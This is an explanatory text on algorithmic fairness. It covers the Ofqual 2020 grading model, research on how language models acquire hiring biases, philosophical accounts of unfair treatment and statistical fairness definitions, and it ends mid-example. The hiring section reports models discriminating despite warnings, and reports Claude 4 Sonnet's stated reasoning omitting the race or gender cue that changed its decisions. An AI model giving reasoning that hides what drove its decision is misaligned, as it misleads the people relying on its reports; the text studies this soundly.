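If H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, they received the statistical model's grades. Between those limits, the weight on the teachers' grades was (15 − H)/10. A class of 8 with 24 past students has an H of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30 per cent.

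In effect, Ofqual accepted the teachers' upward bias in small classes to avoid the model's high variance. It could have offset the effect on national results by lowering grades in large classes, but decided that this would be unfair to the students in them. As a result, grades exceeded the national prediction by much more in some subjects than in others. In German, 70 per cent of schools and colleges had classes small enough to receive their teachers' grades, and the share of A and A* grades was 15.8 percentage points above the prediction. In psychology, 8 per cent did, and the share was 0.5 points above.

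Results also changed by different amounts in different types of school.

| Type of school or college | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Small classes are a likely reason for the private schools' larger gain, although these figures do not separate class size from other differences. Stinson writes that private school students' grades rose on average, while those of students from state schools in poor neighbourhoods fell. Ofqual's figures show that private schools' results did improve on 2019, but so did those of comprehensives. The process rarely raised teachers' grades at any type of school. It lowered 39.1 per cent of all grades, left 58.7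 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent.

Stinson uses the case to show that bias can come from a model when the data are sound. The past results were real and covered every school. In Stinson's view, the fault lay in tying a student's grade so closely to the school's record. An outstanding student at a school that had never had an A* had little chance of the grade she would have earned. Stinson says the model could not give anyone at such a school an A*, which is slightly too strong, because the adjustment for earlier exams left a little room. Like the group that repays unusually well, the outstanding student lost out because the model assumed she resembled other people.

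Ofqual reported "no evidence" that the process had introduced bias. It had checked whether the process advantaged or disadvantaged demographic and socio-economic groups, and a process can pass that check while consistently underestimating strong students at schools with weak records. Ofqual also emphasised that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student can lose her university place over a single grade.

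The regulator wrote that giving many students too low a grade would have "far more significant consequences" than giving many too high a grade. It weighed this against the credibility of the grades, fairness to students in the years before and after, and the education secretary's instruction to keep the distribution close to that of previous years. It decided to keep national results broadly stable and to be lenient where it could.

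Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* states that the process "did not command public confidence". The policy changed in August after days of protest. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) defines the final grade as the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This rule creates a statistical bias, because the higher of two uncertain estimates is too high on average even if each is unbiased. It protected students from a low calculated grade, but students from other years had to compete for places and jobs against people with more generous grades.

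## How language models acquire preferences between groups

In the earlier cases, somebody chose a label to predict, a way to weigh mistakes or a threshold for the decision. An employer who screens applicants with a general-purpose language model may choose none of these. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue a passage. The employer can paste in a résumé and ask for a yes or no, and the answer depends partly on tendencies the model had already acquired. Here, a "preference" between groups means that the model systematically gives one group more favorable answers. It does not imply a wish or an intention.

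### Whose values enter at each stage

In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next word well in books, websites and other text. The model mostly picks up the values of the people who wrote the text, along with the developers' views about what to include. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed stereotypes through more than 780 saved versions of OLMo 2, Pythia and other models. For example, they compared the probabilities each version gave to a sentence about "lazy" Italians and one about "diligent" Italians. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias towards stereotypes arose mostly in the first 7 per cent of pretraining. It was stronger where the training text paired the group with the stereotyped trait more often. A model that has learned to link men with engineering could score a man's résumé higher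 than a woman's for an engineering job.

Developers next train the model to act as an assistant, which they call post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, so the values of whoever wrote or selected the examples enter. Preference training follows. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

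P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, its score will be about 0.85 higher. A model that simply maximised the score would give answer 1 every time, rather than seven times in ten, and the other 30 raters would have no influence on it. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which learning separate rewards for raters with different preferences narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

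The choice of raters therefore matters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out that developers typically use convenient raters, which over-represents some groups. Models they trained on ratings from a panel chosen by lottery to meet demographic quotas came closer to principles drawn from a representative sample of the American public. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models match some groups' opinions poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes.

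Developers can also have an AI model rate answers according to written principles. The ratings then reflect the values of the people who wrote the principles, along with any tendencies of the rating model. "Treat candidates alike" and "avoid answers that could disadvantage a minority" would lead to the same ratings for most résumés, but the second might tip a close decision towards a minority candidate. Ratings can affect hiring decisions even if nobody had hiring in mind. For example, raters who mark down insulting remarks about women in ordinary conversation could teach a model a broader habit of favouring women, which would carry over to résumés.

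### Hiring with realistic context

Researchers look for these tendencies with paired tests, submitting the same application twice and changing only the name or the stated group. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models with publicly downloadable weights (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 24B). The study put names suggesting Black or White men and women on real résumés from information technology and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also warned against discrimination, in one of four wordings.

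With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might supply, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Despite the warnings, the models then consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

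The praise for diversity in Meta's description does not seem to explain the result, because the gaps were about as large after the researchers removed it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10-per-cent instruction. The written reasoning did not help identify the cause. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

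Changing the open models' internal representations worked better than prompting. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u, scaled to length 1. If b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, they replaced each activation v with

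v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This puts every candidate at the same point along the direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also reduced gaps when the only sign of a candidate's race was their college, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make this edit.

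### Opposite directions and null results

Later tests show how much the answer depends on the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American jobs, identical except for a typically Black or White name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the White candidate got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates was therefore

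(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

Every model from 2024 or later either favoured Black candidates or had no clear racial gap. The pattern for gender was similar. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
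| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Neither gap for GPT-5.4-mini is distinguishable from zero. The direction reversed between models from the same company, so a result for an old model is poor evidence about its successor.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested mostly newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first affected the rankings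 at least about as much as any demographic effect. However, their minimal prompts left out the company details that had produced gaps for Karvonen and Marks, so the null result could reflect the simpler prompts as well as the newer models.

Language models might learn to undertreat the pain of minority patients, as American clinicians have done. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave pain cases to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction within one model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. The data ruled out a difference of one point on the ten-point pain scale. The results for opioid recommendations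 were less precise, and the first of the two experiments could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points.

Other tests have found disadvantages for women and minorities. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive language in job adverts lowered women's scores in tests of six open models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment with GPT-4 Turbo found racial disparities in 6,000 mortgage applications. The applications stated the applicant's race, so the experiment did not test whether the model would infer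 race from proxies.

### Tracing a gap to a stage of training

To find where a gap between groups came from, researchers compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version, because paired tests of finished models do not show this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's group. Post-trained models chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. In ten matched pairs of models, post-training made the preferences for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

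These multiples partly reflect a more general change, in which the models' choices became less random and everything they responded to had a larger effect. The base models hardly responded to qualifications either, and post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352 per cent. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by more than this, which suggests a further cause, but the disability penalty grew by less.

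Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only family they tested with fully open training data. Among the examples about safety, material advocating equality for disabled people was 34 per cent rarer than material advocating gender equality, and 40 per cent rarer than material advocating racial equality. A judgment about which groups need attention, or simple neglect, could therefore lead to a difference in hiring. Confirming this would require retraining the model on different examples.

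In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, and found that post-training made callbacks for older applicants 3.6 per cent less likely. In Olmo, this change came during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved selection on skills and experience. Post-trained models also agreed with one another more, and the share of applicants they consistently rejected was 17.3 per cent, up from 5.6 per cent for the base models. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. An applicant rejected by one employer's model is therefore more likely to be rejected by another's.

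One hypothesis, from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), is that training meant to prevent harm to marginalised groups overcorrects. In the paper's tests of six models, every gender gap detected favoured women and every racial gap detected favoured minorities. Overcorrection alone does not explain why models penalised older and disabled applicants, although developers may have paid less attention to those groups.

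Yahia and colleagues measured which sentences a model makes more probable, not whom it would hire, so their finding that post-training barely changes stereotypes does not necessarily contradict the results above. Either can change without the other. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that each stage of post-training raised the odds that a model would make an unspecified character female, while the base model's stereotypes about occupations persisted.

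A model's preferences may depend more on what raters compare than on the training stage at which they compare it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined a tendency to prefer harmless options, which is unrelated to groups. The tendency appeared in Olmo 3.1 Instruct during preference training on comparisons of chat answers, but not in Olmo 3 Think, which went through the same stages with comparisons of reasoning quality.

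### What a paired test can show

A paired test detects whether an answer changes with a cue, but the cue may signal more than group membership, as when a name also suggests class or education. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male résumés had "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". When the researchers separated this wording from the name, title and pronouns, those three cues accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

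A model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews found that Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1 per cent of pairs when they repeated the prompt, and in 18.8 per cent when they also changed the patient's stated identity. The 18.8 per cent would look like strong evidence of bias without the repeated-prompt result for comparison.

A paired test also does not show whether decisions are accurate. Suppose the lender with faulty records for group B assesses its files with a language model whose decisions do not depend on names. Swapping the names changes no decisions, so the paired gap is zero, but the faulty records still cause the model to underestimate how likely group B is to repay. If the gap were three points, the lender would need to know who repays to tell whether the model's decisions are too lenient for one group or too harsh for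 the other.

### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should sometimes treat groups differently, although a paired test normally counts any such difference as a fault. In one of the paper's examples, a clothing shop forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. If a model is asked whether the shop may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab, it should distinguish between the two, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion.

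They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups, and used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was due)

A model that always treated groups alike would score zero on difference awareness. Drawing distinctions everywhere could earn a model a high score on that measure, but would lower its score on the second. The tests covered ten models available in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness, and sometimes made it abandon a correct factual answer.

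In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often tell when group membership matters but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

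The hijab question has a legal answer, but Zhang and colleagues used only the questions that depend on values. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black or White Americans among college teachers, and "no effort is needed" counts as wrong. An opponent of affirmative action would consider that answer correct. Developers make a value commitment whether they train a model to match that answer key or to ignore group membership.

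## When biased treatment is unfair

Statistical bias and unfair treatment can occur together or separately, as these four cases show.

| | Plausibly unfair | Not obviously unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically biased | A lender refuses good borrowers in group B because its records wrongly list some of them as defaulters | A lender's scores are too low because it gave defaults extra weight in training, but it lowers its cut-off to match |
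| Statistically unbiased | An insurer charges a woman more because her partner's violence has raised her risk of death | An insurer charges a man more because his hobby, skydiving, has raised his risk of death |

The abused woman, Amy, is an example from *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020). Amy is more likely to die in the coming year than a similar woman whose partner is not violent, and leaving her partner would not make her safe, because women who leave are at particular risk. A premium that matches her risk has no statistical bias. The insurer calculates the skydiver's premium in the same way, so if Amy's premium is unfair and the skydiver's is not, the accuracy of the estimates can't explain the difference.

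An uneven pattern isn't always wrong. Alphabetical sorting delayed school for pupils in Toronto, but it did no harm in the examination hall. Stinson explains the difference with Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, under which a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. It is less clear whether the school boards should have foreseen the delay, so the pupils may have had a fair complaint even if nobody was to blame.

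A refused loan is always a loss to the applicant, so whether a refusal is unfair depends almost entirely on whether its grounds are inappropriate. Philosophers give several explanations of what makes a ground inappropriate.

### Claims and their strength

According to the philosopher John Broome, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A person's claim to a good is a reason to give it to her that comes from a duty owed to her, for example because she needs the good or has a right to it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy both equally is to give it to neither, which would waste the kidney. Broome thinks a lottery is the best compromise, since it at least gives them equal chances. His principle explains Stinson's cases well. All the Toronto pupils had an equal claim to schooling, and the boards met some of those claims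 two weeks late.

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Holm (2023) argues that several competing statistical measures of fairness are all applications of Broome's principle. On this reading, people who prefer different measures agree about what fairness is but disagree about what gives someone a claim. For instance, if being able to repay gives an applicant a claim to a loan, applicants in both groups who can repay should have the same chance of getting one.

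In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Castro and Loi object that a group's rate is not an individual's chance. In the lending example, the system approves 480 of the 600 people in group A who would repay, a rate of 0.80. But an applicant's file fully determines the system's decision, so 480 of these people had a chance of 1 and the other 120 had a chance of 0. Giving group B the same rate would not give anyone a 0.80 chance of approval.

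In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro tries to rescue Holm's idea by asking what would have happened if an irrelevant fact about a person had been different. Suppose a patient with friends at the hospital wins the kidney lottery. The draw was fair in this respect if the losers would still have lost even if they had been the ones with friends there. This is true even if the laws of physics had already determined the result. For the lender, the equivalent question is whether a refused borrower in group B would have got the loan if she had belonged to group A.

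Broome doesn't offer a general theory of claims, and this matters more for loans than for schooling. A child plainly has a claim to be taught, but it is less clear that a stranger has a claim on a private lender's money. If she has none, Broome's principle does not apply when the lender refuses her a loan.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman argues that the insurer compounds an injustice, whether or not Amy has a claim to cheap insurance. The insurer makes the harm of an earlier wrong worse, and it takes that wrong, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) reports her contrasting example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The new business makes the competitor's losses worse, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if he opened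 it because of the robbery or its effects.

Lenders can compound injustice even when their data is accurate. Hellman imagines, for example, Darnell, whose salary is low because employers have discriminated against him for being Black. A lender that refuses him a loan because of his salary adds to the harm. If it uses credit history, health and marital status instead, it may still add to the harm, because low pay can damage a credit record, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to be married.

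Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, and that other reasons can outweigh it. A lender has good reason to avoid defaults, so her principle may change the outcome only for applicants just below the threshold. She thinks the reason is strong enough in Amy's case, but an insurer might lose customers to its rivals if it were the only one to ignore abuse. The law may therefore have to bind all insurers, as it does in many American states.

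A lender seldom knows why an applicant's salary is low. Hellman answers that the lender should act on the best evidence it has, and that its reason not to compound injustice is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused the low salary. It is also unclear why only injustice should count. Hellman imagines a prisoner, Brett, whose father and brother are both in prison. Having criminal relatives predicts reoffending, but growing up with them may have been bad luck rather than a wrong anyone did to him. Hellman allows that people may also have a reason not to compound misfortune.

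Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, finds several problems with how Hellman formulates the duty. Elsewhere he contrasts it with a simpler one, the duty not to cause additional harm to people who are unjustly worse off. If the lender refuses Darnell because he forgot to pay a bill he could easily afford, the refusal goes against only the second duty. Injustice played no part in the missed payment, so the refusal doesn't compound injustice, but Darnell is still unjustly poor and the refusal makes him worse off.

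Eidelson also suspects that Hellman's cases are persuasive largely because there is a general reason to avoid burdening people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. He thinks the rest of their persuasiveness comes from what such decisions express, since an insurer that treats abuse as just another variable may seem to accept the abuse. As evidence, he describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. If someone turns her down because of a generalisation about Black candidates, the decision does not worsen any earlier injustice to her, but it seems objectionable for the same reason as the other decisions.

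### Patterned inequality

Eidelson himself objects to accurate predictions because of their future effects. He argues that the same amount of inequality does more harm when it follows race or another socially important trait. Employers start to use the trait as a sign of skill. People who expect to be passed over then have less reason to acquire skills, which strengthens the correlation between the trait and skill. Where friends and neighbours mostly belong to the same group, one person's bad luck also harms the prospects of others.

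Predictive systems reinforce this cycle by directing opportunities to people who already have advantages. This would happen even if a decision maker knew for certain who would perform best. Real predictions make it worse, because disadvantaged people who would do well tend to have less in common with other high performers, so they are harder to identify.

On this view, lending to more people is not always better. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, their group might end up further behind, and Eidelson would then favour the original criteria. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* also recommends asking whether an algorithm perpetuates social stratification, instead of whether its rates are equal between groups.

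The disadvantage of Eidelson's argument is that it gives the refused applicant no complaint of her own. In his view, anti-discrimination law protects her because helping her improves the wider pattern. Someone equally poor gets no such protection if their group is doing well. Eidelson accepts this and adds that some discrimination also wrongs individuals by failing to respect them as equals or as people who make their own choices.

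### Judging people by what others did

An applicant who is refused a loan might complain that the lender judged her by how other people behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of what treating her as an individual would require. Some philosophers would forbid judgments based on her membership of certain groups, while others would require the lender to look for more detailed information. In earlier work, Eidelson allowed decision makers to use statistics about race and sex as long as they also considered how the person had used her autonomy. For a lender, this might include whether she had chosen to pay her rent before other bills.

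However, all prediction generalises. A lender that narrows its comparison from "people in this postcode" to "people in this postcode who have never missed a rent payment" still judges the applicant by other people, though by fewer of them. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defends generalisation, argues that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences between people. For example, airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers pose much less risk than others. Searching only the riskier passengers could seem less fair.

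Schauer can still support bans on some accurate generalisations. In a passage that Eidelson quotes, he explains the ban on sex discrimination as a deliberate underuse of generalisations about sex, because people tend to exaggerate and overuse them. This is a reason to be careful with particular generalisations, but doesn't imply that generalising is wrong in itself. A borrower has a better complaint if the lender ignored evidence about her that it could easily have obtained.

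### Arbitrary rules and exclusion

Some rules are bad generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose data happen to include several people named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, so its program gives the next applicant named Jamila a lower score. If the name has no connection with repayment, the rule is arbitrary. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman 2022) argues that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is probably harming her company, but applicants have no general right to have her pursue its interests competently.

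By Creel and Hellman's definition, to prove a lender's rule arbitrary, a borrower would have to show that the lender could have used another rule that served the lender's aims better across all cases. A mistake in her own case isn't enough, because every rule produces some mistakes.

They think the situation changes when many companies make the same decision. More than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same tool, Hirevue, to screen job candidates. To see why sharing a system matters, suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of the 600 good borrowers in group A. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a particular good borrower is

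0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

On average, fewer than one of the 600 would be unable to borrow anywhere. If all five lenders used the same system, 120 would be unable to borrow. Each lender's error rate is the same in both situations, so auditing the lenders one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform rather than less arbitrary, for instance by adding some randomness. They accept that a shared rule with good reasons behind it can also exclude people everywhere. Unlike an arbitrary rule, it has some justification, but how much is enough remains an open question. Requiring only a rational reason would be too weak a test because, as *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, data analysis can make almost any fact about a person look relevant.

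### When a feature is a proxy

Laws that forbid lenders to use race would achieve little if lenders could get the same results from postcodes. Removing postcodes may not help, since the program may use other features that carry the same information. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem, and it raises the question of when a permitted feature counts as a proxy for a forbidden one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination but people disagree about what it is.

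Two examples show the disagreement. In one, a lender's program has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict repayment in a city with segregated housing. In the other, a hiring program has no data on sex but marks down graduates of certain women's colleges, because the company's earlier recruits from those colleges did badly as software engineers.

| Account | A feature is a proxy if | Postcode for race | Women's college for sex |
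|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | It correlates strongly with the trait | Yes, if housing is segregated enough | Unclear: nearly all the graduates are women, but most women are not graduates |
| Information | It predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait | No, because it also reflects wealth and income | Yes, if the college itself makes no difference |
| Explanatory | Past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does | Yes, because of housing discrimination | Plausibly, if the colleges exist because others shut women out |
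| Intention | Someone uses it in order to select by the trait | Only if the lender chose it for that reason | Only if the employer chose it for that reason |

The information account, from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, is easiest to explain with numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of a company's male recruits and 40 per cent of its female recruits succeed, wherever they studied, and half of its applicants are women. With no information about an applicant, a program would estimate her chance of success at 50 per cent. Adding that she went to a women's college would lower the estimate to 40 per cent, but if the program already had her sex, adding the college would not change the estimate. Now suppose that 50 per cent of borrowers repay in one postcode and 70 per cent in another, whatever their race. A lender that already knew an applicant's race could still use her postcode to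 better predict whether she would repay.

Many people nevertheless feel that postcodes are a proxy for race, which supports the explanatory account. That account has trouble with another example from Prince and Schwarcz, in which a life insurer is not allowed to use genetic information but notices that an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership looks like an obvious proxy for the gene, but past injustice doesn't explain who joins, because people with the disease would want one another's company even in a society that had always treated them well.

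The intention account comes from the US Supreme Court. In 1979 it considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for government jobs. Nearly 98 per cent of veterans were men, but the Court declined to treat the law as sex discrimination because it found no evidence that legislators had passed it to exclude women. By this standard, hardly any programs use proxies, since their builders seldom choose features in order to exclude a group.

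In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), Hellman concludes that each account describes a way people use the word "proxy", and that examples can't show which is correct. She thinks that when people consider the Facebook case, they are really asking whether the insurer should need as strong a justification for using the membership as for using the gene. The answer depends on why using the protected trait is wrong. Someone who objects to compounding injustice has good reason to scrutinise postcodes, while someone who objects only to deliberate exclusion has little. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense is therefore the conclusion of an argument about unfairness, so it can't also be evidence for that conclusion.

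The Toronto case shows that treatment can be unfair even when it is hard to identify a proxy. Stinson calls the first letter of a surname a proxy for race, and calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of White people. But the other 93 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had different initials, so race only weakly predicts the initial. The school boards weren't predicting anything, and no injustice explains why many Chinese surnames begin with Z. The treatment was still unfair because the pupils missed two weeks of school to which they had as good a claim as anyone.

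### Whether race and sex are separate from the features

The accounts of proxies generally treat race or sex as separate from the feature that serves as its proxy. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, question that separation. Suppose a program that has no data on sex learns that people with mathematics degrees make good programmers. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in that society, the program is already using sex. In a later paper, Hu suggests that being socially subordinated and heavily policed may similarly be part of what it is to be Black. If so, deleting racial labels from the data would not make a program blind to race.

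If this is right, it is hard to compare people who are alike in everything except race. A researcher who matches Black and White applicants by income may remove part of the difference she wants to study. Castro's test has the same problem, because it is unclear what else about a woman in group B would have to change for her to belong to group A.

Weinberger replies that researchers can still study discrimination causally if they focus on the signals of race and sex. A researcher can change the name on an application, even though nobody can change the applicant's race and leave the rest of her life as it was. This works well for names, but it is less clear how it would help with income or a mathematics degree, which a lender or employer may have good reason to consider anyway.

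Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view also doesn't determine which decisions are unfair. Having a mathematics degree might be part of what it is to be a man and still be a good reason to hire someone as a programmer. Their argument affects which decisions count as based on sex, and so which ones need a special justification, but an employer may be able to provide one.

### One refused borrower

Suppose a woman in group B applies for a loan that she would repay. The lender's records omit many of the informal loans that people in her community have repaid, so the system underestimates how likely she is to repay and the lender refuses her.

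| Account | Whether the refusal is unfair to her |
|---|---|
| Claims | Yes, if being able to repay gives her a claim to the loan and the lender would have approved her in group A |
| Compounding injustice | Yes, if her community borrowed informally because banks had unjustly turned it away |
| Treatment as an individual | Yes, if the lender ignored evidence about her that it could easily have obtained |
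| Patterned inequality | Not to her personally, but the refusal does social harm if her group is already disadvantaged |
| Exclusion | Only if other lenders refuse her for the same reason |

These answers depend on the facts. If her repayments are missing only because a credit agency mixed up some files, refusing her the loan does not compound an injustice, though her claim to it may be as strong as before.

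Suppose the lender corrects its records, and its estimates for group B are right on average. It still refuses her because of her low salary, which is the result of discrimination by employers. The statistical bias is gone, but Hellman's objection to the refusal is clearer than before. Castro's test is inconclusive, because the lender would also have refused her if she had been in group A with the same salary, but in group A she might have earned more.

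The accounts also disagree about who else has a complaint. The lender refuses 120 people in group A who would repay. If being able to repay gives people a claim to a loan, each of them has the same claim as she does, and those whom every other lender also refuses are excluded just as thoroughly. But refusing them does not deepen a pattern of disadvantage, and it compounds an earlier injustice only if they have suffered one. A regulator who cared most about claims would try to reduce wrongful refusals in both groups, while one who cared most about patterned inequality would start with group B.

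## The competing statistical definitions of fairness

A regulator checking whether a lender treats two groups fairly needs something to measure. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, most of which require some rate to be equal in both groups. The definitions differ in which rate they use, and each addresses a different complaint about unfairness.

### Definitions that compare groups

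Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left-hand side is the share of people in group A whom the lender approves. This definition addresses the complaint that one group gets fewer loans. An auditor can check it without knowing who repaid, which *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) gives as one reason many legal and professional frameworks use it.

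Equalized odds compares only people who have the same outcome:

P(approved | repays, group A) = P(approved | repays, group B)

P(approved | defaults, group A) = P(approved | defaults, group B)

Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because perfect predictions always satisfy it, whereas they violate demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. The paper also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates but sets no condition for people who would default.

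Predictive parity requires approvals to be right equally often:

P(repays | approved, group A) = P(repays | approved, group B)

If approved borrowers in group B repaid more often than those in group A, group B's borrowers might suspect that the lender had held them to a stricter standard.

Calibration within groups applies a similar test to every score s:

P(repays | score s, group A) = P(repays | score s, group B) = s

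Calibration requires scores to match actual repayment rates in each group, not only overall. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a lender would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

Calibrated scores can still be crude. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If both groups default equally often within each postcode, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in areas with many defaults.

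In the lending example, the lender's records wrongly list 100 of group B's repayers as defaulters. An auditor who relied on those records would get these results:

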